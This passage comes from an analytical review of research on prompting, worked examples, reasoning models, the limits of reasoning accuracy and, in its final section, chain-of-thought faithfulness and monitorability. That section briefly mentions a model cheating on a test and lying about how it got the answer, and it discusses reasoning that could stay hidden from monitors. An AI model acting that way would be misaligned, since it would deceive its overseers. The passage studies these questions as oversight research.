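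Examples raised accuracy by 16 to 18 points for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 72B. Cheng and colleagues had found no benefit for the same Qwen models on mathematics, so a model can be strong enough to do without examples on one task and still need them on another. The five models that scored below 62% without examples all gained from them. Of the three that scored above 73%, only Qwen3.5 27B gained. On the medium problems, all eight models did better with examples, but the strongest gained only a few points.

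Some of this improvement may be a CoT gain, if the examples prompted models to write out steps they would otherwise have skipped. But the distractions lowered the scores of all eight models, leaving Llama 3.1 8B slightly below its zero-shot score, so the content of the examples had some effect.

Examples also help with dates and clock times, where the rules are less regular than in arithmetic. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested this on 500 questions, using examples of the same type as each question. Gemma 2 9B scored 12.0% with no examples, 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. The paper concludes that examples do more than fix the format, though the benefit varied between models. Without examples, one of the Llama models mostly repeated the prompt instead of answering, so its large improvement is weak evidence that examples help reasoning.

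Another scoring problem may affect the paper's result for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy seems to fall from 76.6% with two examples to 65.8% with eight. But some replies from models that the researchers accessed over the internet were missing, and they counted these as wrong. There were 478 replies with two examples and only 412 with eight. If these counts are for GPT-5-nano, about 80% of its replies were correct in both cases, and the missing replies explain the decline.

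Results for images and speech show that how much examples help depends on what the model lacks. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested tasks such as naming colours and counting, using pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect. Going from no examples to 16 greatly raised the probability of the correct answer on these pictures but barely changed it on ordinary ones. In speech tasks, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that one example raised one model's compliance with the required output format from 66.8% to 98.0%. But the examples did not teach models the tasks themselves, even when they included reasoning written by a stronger model.

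### How much of an example a model needs

If examples mainly convey a format, most of their text should be unnecessary. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested this on turning requests for computer programs into logical formulas, a task that has little to do with mathematics. They automatically deleted pieces of a 1,749-character prompt containing worked examples, restoring a piece only if its removal changed the model's output. They repeated this with smaller and smaller pieces until no further deletion was possible.

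Across six models and two temperature settings, an average of 65.3% of the characters could be removed. Llama 3.3 70B needed about an eighth of the text at temperature 0, while Llama 3.1 8B needed about half. Labels and formula structure tended to remain, and notes on how one request related to the next were the most likely to be removed. The models relied mainly on the pattern of the output.

Larger models generally needed less text, but size explained only about half of the variation. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, needed more text than Llama 3.1 8B. Alfageeh and colleagues attribute much of the rest to differences between model families. Their statistical test can't show this because it treats each of the six models as its own family, so it measures only differences between individual models.

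The shortened prompts also had to reproduce the output for only two test inputs, so some of the deleted text might matter for other inputs. They did not always work on other models either. At temperature 0, none of the other five models produced a valid answer from the prompt shortened for Qwen2.5 32B. One model may need text that another does not, which is a reason to be careful with general rules about how many examples a prompt should contain.

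## 2024 to 2026: instructions and examples for reasoning models

Most of the models in the last section wrote out steps even when the prompt contained only the problem. Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning whatever the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The team rewarded solutions that reached the right answer in the required format, regardless of the steps, and training made the higher-scoring solutions more probable. On AIME 2024, a competition of 30 problems, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the replies grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

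Every prompt used to train R1-Zero contained one problem and an instruction to reason before answering, similar to Kojima and colleagues' instruction. The prompts included no worked examples. R1's training was longer and also included solutions written in a conversational style.

Adding "Let's think step by step" doesn't measure the CoT gain for reasoning models, or for other models that write steps by default, because they already reason without the prompt. Measuring the gain requires a comparison with reasoning turned off. Comparing performance with and without worked examples still works as before.

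### Developers' advice

The DeepSeek team reports that R1 is sensitive to prompts and that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", but gives no figures for the degradation. It recommends describing the problem directly and stating the output format, without examples.

OpenAI's advice for o1 and o3-mini, its early reasoning models, was similar but milder. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, the company told users to avoid the phrase "think step by step" because the models had already learned to do this in training. VentureBeat's *How to prompt on OpenAI o1* quotes a warning that older-style instructions and examples "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it".

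Both companies leave the reasoning to the model, but OpenAI allows for examples that show what the answer should look like. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its guide as recommending a prompt without examples first, then a few if needed. The guide also advises including only the most relevant parts of any background documents, so that the model does not overcomplicate its answer. OpenAI's general page about prompting recommends the same order and suggests showing the model the output format, for instance with a template for a list of names.

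### Reasoning effort

A setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, has largely replaced the chain-of-thought instruction. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at four effort levels on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points, which is close to the gain from CoT prompting.

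The study also posed each problem in two equivalent forms and checked whether the model's answers agreed. Low effort raised agreement by 16.8 points overall but was enough only for shorter chains. At a chain length of 1,024, agreement was down to 78.0% with low effort but remained nearly perfect with medium and high effort.

More reasoning effort brings diminishing returns on some tasks. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted the success of research ideas more accurately at each higher effort setting, but the gains shrank. Qwen3 gained about 5 points with its reasoning mode on. Llama 3.1, which has no such mode, fell from 30.02% to 27.38% accuracy when instructed to reason.

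They take this as evidence that trained reasoning is more reliable than prompted reasoning. But on a second test set, from another group, Llama 3.1 scored 12.80% without reasoning and 36.29% with it. Prompting thus had opposite effects on two versions of much the same task, so the first result alone is weak evidence about the instruction.

A token limit can also undo the benefit of reasoning. In the logic study, Qwen3.5-27B could use up to 24,000 tokens per problem. It solved every original problem it finished, but it ran out of tokens on the others, so its overall accuracy on the original problems was 87.0%.

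### A study in which prompts helped

The developers' advice seems to conflict with Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, who report that the instruction or worked examples improved reasoning models in 72% of their comparisons. They tested seven open models on six mathematics datasets. Five were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek had trained smaller existing models on R1's output. The figures below are for three of those five:

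| Model | Dataset | Problem alone (%) | With the instruction (%) | With five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | GSM8K | 35.7 | 69.6 | 81.1 |
| R1-7B | MATH | 29.4 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| R1-7B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| R1-8B | GSM8K | 78.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| R1-8B | MATH | 64.3 | 68.4 | 66.7 |
| R1-8B | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| R1-32B | GSM8K | 82.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| R1-32B | MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
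| R1-32B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

Worked examples beat the instruction in 23 of the 30 comparisons on the R1 models. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary models on mathematics.

The scores in the "problem alone" column are suspiciously low. R1-7B solved 35.7% of GSM8K, while Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model of the same size, solved 88.6% when Pushkin and colleagues gave it only the problem. Ge and colleagues put the problem after the word "Question" and ended the prompt with "Answer", and in many cases the models then wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. Such a prompt tends to make a model give a number straight away, much as the direct prompts of 2022 did. So the gains probably come largely from getting the models to reason at all, which a reasoning model would normally do without help.

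R1-8B's results give this explanation some support. Its prompt labelled the two parts as a user's and an assistant's turns, which is closer to how people use a chat model, and its scores on the bare problem were far higher. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 10.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With that higher baseline, both the instruction and the examples lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, another competition. But R1-8B is based on a Llama model and the others in the table on Qwen models, so the prompt may not be the only cause.

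Ge and colleagues conclude that larger models gain little on easy datasets and a lot on hard ones, and that smaller models show the opposite pattern. Part of this comes from measuring gains as a percentage of the starting score. R1-1.5B's rise from 5.7% to 32.8% on GSM8K counts as a gain of 475%, while R1-32B could gain at most 21% there because it started at 82.7%. They also limited replies to 2,048 tokens on the easier datasets, which may have cut off long reasoning and favoured prompts that produce short solutions.

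They attribute the benefit of prompting to less overthinking. On AIME 2024, R1-32B wrote an average of 414 "reflections", such as "Wait", per problem when given only the problem, and 2.6 when also given five examples. The examples raised accuracy from 10.0% to 43.3%. But the instruction cut reflections to 7.8 and led to only one more correct answer out of 30, so having fewer reflections can't be what raised accuracy.

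Counts this high seem more likely to come from a model stuck in a loop than from one checking its work too often. R1-1.5B averaged 838 reflections in replies of at most 32,768 tokens, or at least one every 39 tokens on average. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, which makes such repetition more likely.

The examples also changed how the models reasoned. On MATH, correct solutions clustered around 100 tokens, about the length of the solutions in the prompt. The models were imitating short textbook solutions instead of reasoning at length. This worked better than answering with only a number, but the study doesn't show that it works better than the long reasoning DeepSeek trained the models to do.

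Ge and colleagues also report that one example works best for all models and datasets. However, they give scores by number of examples only for four models on AIME 2024, and one of those models did equally well with four examples. R1-32B scored 56.7% with one example and 43.3% with five, a difference of four problems.

### Long solutions as examples

*From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models, including some of the R1 distillations, examples that were relevant to the test problem and contained long reasoning like the models' own. Compared with no examples, one example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy also fell on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, by 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three.

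These results fit DeepSeek's warning better than Ge and colleagues' results do, and the most likely reason for the conflict is the difference in baselines. The trade-off between guidance and distraction that Pushkin and colleagues describe would apply here too. Unfamiliar style can't explain the harm, at least for the distilled models, because they learned from reasoning in the same style as the examples.

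Prompt length may explain some of it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B's replies to MATH-500 problems with and without a long input in the prompt. With the long input, the model's reasoning shrank by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With reasoning mode off, replies shrank by only 19%. Several worked examples with long reasoning also make the prompt long, so they might shorten the model's own reasoning regardless of their content. Shorter reasoning could reduce accuracy on problems that need many steps in sequence, but on easier ones it might remove only needless checking.

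Still, "consistently degrades" is too strong as a general rule. Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models generally improved as they added examples. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) tried different numbers of examples on 100 problems with a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, and found that the best number depended on both the model and the task. Users will have to test whether examples help a given reasoning model on hard mathematics.

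### Examples that show a convention

Examples can serve a different purpose when the difficulty is knowing what the user wants. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. Accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30, the opposite of what DeepSeek's warning suggests. A model can't work out by reasoning alone where a particular dataset draws the line between a positive and a very positive review, but 30 examples give it a good idea.

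Examples can also show models which evidence matters in a specialist field. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) asked models to estimate patients' risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Models averaged 0.552 with no examples, 0.563 with an instruction to reason, and 0.648 with worked examples.

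The study compared the reasoning of one small model, Qwen3-8B, under the last two prompts. With examples, the model mentioned evidence from cognitive tests in 99% of cases, up from 70%, and neurological signs or delirium in 80%, up from 13%. A score of 0.648 is still poor for a medical test, but the examples improved the model's choice of evidence, whereas the instruction did almost nothing.

A convention can have drawbacks, however. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 60 kinds of quantitative science problem, such as predicting when a cooling object will reach a certain temperature. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and half also included ten solved cases that gave the inputs and the answer but no working. GPT-4o then classified each solution by whether it derived the answer from a scientific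 formula, estimated it from the pattern in the examples, or mixed the two.

| Field | Accuracy, no examples (%) | Accuracy, ten examples (%) | Formula only, no examples (%) | Formula only, ten examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 65.7 |

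The examples made the model rely less on formulas in every field, although those formulas had generated the examples. One economics problem asked for the consumer surplus in a market with two firms. Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived the correct answer, 1,481.5. With them, it calculated the quantity sold correctly but then interpolated linearly between two of the examples and got 1,544.8. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also lost accuracy in economics and gained it in geoscience.

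Jang and colleagues attribute the economics loss to this change of method, but judging by their counts, it seems to account for only about half. Even solutions that still used the formula throughout were right less often with examples (78.2%) than without (88.3%). This drop accounts for about 49 of the 94 correct answers lost, assuming the problems in this group were no harder than the rest.

In a geoscience task that asks how long sediment takes to settle after a change in depth, GPT-5.2 knew the law but subtracted the change when the task meant it to be added. The examples made the right direction clear. Jang and colleagues describe the gain as interpolation that hides a loss of scientific reasoning. That is true of some answers, since 32% of the correct ones with examples lacked a correct derivation. But solutions that used only the formula also improved, from 54.1% to 71.6%, so the examples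 seem mostly to have corrected how the model applied the formula.

When Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific terms with made-up names, accuracy without examples fell to between 2.5% and 13.8%. Ten examples raised it to between 21.7% and 40.0%. Examples are most useful when the wording of a problem does not reveal which rule applies. The model still abandoned formulas when the examples showed full derivations and, in at least some fields, when the prompt named the formula. Jang and colleagues leave open whether much longer reasoning would prevent this.

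Examples can still help the newest models when reasoning is off. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on a puzzle in which fruit names occupy positions in a hidden network and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right. The examples gave instances of the relation the model had to find, but no reasoning to copy. The researchers set reasoning effort to none, or to low for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and limited replies to 16 tokens. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy, and a control with a shuffled query showed that it was not just eliminating wrong options.

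## 2025 to 2026: where the accuracy of reasoning models gives out

Chen and colleagues define a model's reasoning boundary as the greatest difficulty at which it still reaches a chosen accuracy. In 2025, other researchers looked for the limits of reasoning models without using this framework. A group at Apple made puzzles larger until the models failed. A group at Tsinghua University counted the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated how long a task can be before an AI system fails half the time. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the three groups used very different success rates.

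### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles that can be made harder without changing their rules, which GSM8K and MATH don't allow. A simulator for each puzzle checks every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World resembles the puzzle that Stechly and colleagues used.

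The team tested DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, o3-mini at two effort settings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. They analysed 25 replies at each size, allowed no tools, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero on every puzzle:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size *n* | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves at that size |
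|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | about 4 pieces of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to *n* | about 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to *n* | by 30 blocks | not stated |

Versions of the same models without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, fell behind on medium ones, and, like the reasoning models, failed on the largest. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but their reasoning got shorter again near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

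A puzzle that takes fewer moves can be harder for a model. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, yet they failed at River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training. Chen and colleagues' definition allows for this because it sets a separate boundary for each task, so we can infer little from a model's boundary on word problems about how many steps it can manage on other tasks.

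On the Tower of Hanoi, the risk of error per move must rise with the size of the puzzle, as it seemed to for GPT-3.5-Turbo's plans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If its success rate there was 95% and every move carried the same risk of error, it would have solved about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. It solved almost none, and it usually made its first wrong move after 40 or 50 moves.

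### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with writing most of it, argues that the design of the experiments caused the failures.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 from their revised paper. But the limit can't explain failure at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests instead that models cut their answers short, quoting one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But a shortened list would be correct up to where it stops, and Shojaee and colleagues found illegal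 moves early on.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, where its reasoning per request also got shorter. Because the replies were so short, output length is an unlikely cause. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

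Lawsen's second objection is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original paper had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that the models already failed at three pairs.

Later evidence weakens that reply too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It easily solved those with up to three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. A boat for four allows a simple method: one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, and it never separates an actor from their agent. The method fails with a boat for three, which can't hold two pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

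Difficulty therefore did not increase with size, which is a problem for any threshold based on size. Chen and colleagues' formula takes the highest level at which accuracy is sufficient, so a model that fails at five pairs and succeeds at 100 would have a boundary of at least 100. Their binary search assumes that accuracy only falls as the level rises. A meaningful boundary here would have to be measured separately for each boat size, or on a scale that reflects how few solutions there are.

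In his most interesting test, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. The two tests measure different abilities, since the models knew the method but could not reliably write out the 255 moves needed for eight disks. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM essay that welcomed Apple's result, acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

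Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve. If the models already knew the algorithm, no gain would be expected. The team got the same result on Checker Jumping, where the method is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied there tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so the test doesn't isolate the ability to follow prescribed steps.

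Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the scoring accepted any correct one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest. The claim that remains is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It is that reasoning models of early 2025 could not write out long sequences of simple dependent moves without error, even when they had the rule.

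### Newer models on the same puzzles

There is less evidence on newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, three of which (the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing) came from the Apple study. They report that accuracy still falls abruptly, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passes a certain size, and that longer reasoning does not reliably help. The six models also include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the strongest models may lose accuracy at a different puzzle size than the group as a whole.

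They place the collapse at the size where accuracy falls most steeply. For the invented model used earlier, which scored 74% at four steps and 30% at five, that is between four and five steps. This definition doesn't require choosing a minimum accuracy. But every curve has a steepest part, even one that slopes gently from 95% to 85%, so finding that part isn't enough to establish that accuracy collapsed.

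Utsho and colleagues also argue that a model that truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that a sudden fall points to pattern matching. By their own formula, this doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A system that applies the right rule and gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles.

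*LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping only to test execution. Its prompts contain the optimal strategy for both puzzles, which avoids the problem with Apple's Checker Jumping algorithm, and the model has to write every move and resulting position without tools. One of the methods the paper compares gives the model only the current position and asks for one move, so that earlier text can't interfere. This changes the test a good deal, because the surrounding program keeps the record that a chain of thought would otherwise hold.

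### Solving a problem once in many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also write of a reasoning boundary, but they mean the set of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The share of a test set that falls in this group is called pass@k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a problem counts is

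$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In an invented example, a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts | Base model, A (%) | Base model, B (%) | Base model, average (%) | Trained model, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 18.3 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
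| 100 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 93.4 | 50.0 |

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On all six of their mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did far better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with 100. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Two models trained to do well on AIME 2024 started nearly 30% ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually overtook them. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

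Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right answer about 12% of the time. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing explains a few successes, but not the overall pattern. The pattern was similar on programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

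Pass@k requires much lower accuracy than Chen and colleagues' lower boundary. At 128 attempts, a problem that the model solves about 0.5% of the time has an even chance of counting as solved, while their boundary requires 10%. Training can thus raise the 10% boundary, as they report for reasoning models, and still reduce the number of problems that a model solves very rarely, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

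The extra problems solved in 128 attempts help someone who needs an answer only if they can identify the one correct solution. Tests can identify a correct program, but for most mathematics problems the user would have to check every solution, and self-consistency would pick a more common wrong answer. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study capacity, not practical usefulness. They also point out that even random text would eventually contain a solution given enough attempts, so the limit pass@k measures depends on the choice of $k$.

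The prompt also affects the comparison. Researchers usually test base models with worked examples, because without them these models often ramble or ignore the answer format. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave both models the same zero-shot prompt. This is fair to both, but it probably lowered the base models' scores at one attempt, where a single badly formatted reply counts as a failure. A few worked examples might therefore have provided some of the training's apparent benefit at small $k$.

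### Whether training can add new abilities

Shojaee and colleagues ran a related comparison, giving reasoning and ordinary models the same total number of tokens, which allows the ordinary models more attempts. The two kinds of model scored similarly on MATH-500, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The reasoning models kept a lead on AIME 2024, a larger one on AIME 2025, and also stayed ahead on medium-sized puzzles. This limits how far Yue and colleagues' result generalises, though Shojaee and colleagues tested finished commercial and open models, whose ordinary versions had already been trained beyond the base model.

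Another reply is that the training runs were too short or badly organised. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model produces. If it solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts and gets 16 attempts in each round, the number R1-Zero got, it produces a correct solution in only about 8% of rounds. A short run would teach it almost nothing about such problems, but a longer run might, as might a curriculum that builds up to hard problems through easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion on these grounds. Yue and colleagues themselves call for longer training and better exploration, so they attribute the limit to current methods. They also found that distillation from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

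Their evidence comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters and from training methods of early 2025. It shows that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without adding new abilities, but not that it can never add them.

### Tasks measured in human time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system several times on every task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

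METR's measure has the same form as Chen and colleagues' definition, with human time as the difficulty and 50% as the required accuracy. But METR tests agents, which combine a model with software that lets it run code and use other tools. That difference matters a lot on the Tower of Hanoi, where an agent can write the program from Lawsen's test and run it, so the number of disks would hardly affect its accuracy.

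A model's time horizon depends heavily on the accuracy required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. If the fitted curve holds beyond those points, the 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes and the 10% horizon about 200 hours, so nearly everything METR tests would be partly feasible in Chen and colleagues' terms. By contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo's planning accuracy fell from 90% to 10% as the number of steps rose from two to four.

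The curve slopes gently partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent that always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on each task.

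The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives its horizon as roughly 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newest models succeed on many of the hardest ones, which leaves too few tasks beyond their limit to locate it.

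Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the 50% success rate used for METR's time horizon is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that automatically scored tasks are unlike real work. METR accepts much of this. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which horizons on real work are far shorter than on METR's tests, and the gap is widening.

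METR also excludes long tasks that can be split into separate pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. This resembles the distinction in complexity theory between serial and parallel work, though METR applies it to whole projects rather than single operations.

### What a limit depends on

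The definitions differ in what varies and in how often a model has to succeed:

| Measure | What increases | What stays fixed | Success required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Steps, or size of calculation | Task and prompting method | 90% or 10% of attempts |
| Shojaee and colleagues | Size of the puzzle | Rules, basic prompt and ban on tools | Collapse means nearly 0% |
| Yue and colleagues | Number of attempts | Set of problems and zero-shot prompt | One attempt in *k* |
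| METR | Human working time | Collection of tasks | Usually 50% or 80% of attempts |

These studies agree that success becomes less likely as tasks grow, provided that the measure of task size tracks difficulty, and that models with more reasoning training usually do better in a single attempt. METR's figures are the weakest evidence for the second point, because newer models differ from older ones in much more than their reasoning training.

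These limits depend on more than the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave base and trained models the same prompt and got different limits, so the difference came from training. In the Apple study, adding an algorithm to the prompt did not help the models, but letting them answer with a program did, because it changed how much they had to work out in writing. In METR's tests, the tools and the software around the model also matter.

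None of these studies settles whether worked examples let a model solve harder problems. Chen and colleagues assume they do not. Yue and colleagues deliberately left examples out. Shojaee and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi prompt is already few-shot, since it includes a solved three-disk puzzle that lists the moves without any reasoning, and they did not test a version without that example.

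## 2023 to 2026: how far the visible reasoning can be relied on

Written steps can raise a model's accuracy, but people also use them to understand its decisions. A doctor may check the reasoning behind a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, and a developer may read an agent's reasoning to find out why it deleted a file. Both assume that the steps show how the model reached its decision. Many researchers assume this too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in small samples from high-stakes fields: 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

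Faithfulness is how accurately the written steps reflect what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect properties of the model's behaviour from those steps. A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. For instance, a model that cheats on a test might give a false account of where it got the answer, while its steps make the cheating obvious.

### The argument from difficulty

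How far a reader can trust a model's written steps depends partly on whether the model needed them to reach its answer. If it can solve the problem without writing anything, the steps may have no effect on the answer. If it can't, it must do some of the work in the text, where people can read it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It distinguishes the necessity to think out loud, when a model can't do a task otherwise, from the propensity to do so, a habit that further training could remove.

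The argument from necessity assumes that a model can do only a limited amount of serial work in a single pass, that the problem needs more, and that the text is the only way to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. It also assumes that the text means what it appears to mean, which Korbak and colleagues base on pretraining, because it teaches models to use words much as people do. Even if all these assumptions hold, they show only that some of the reasoning is visible, and the visible part could be harmless while the part that matters stays hidden.

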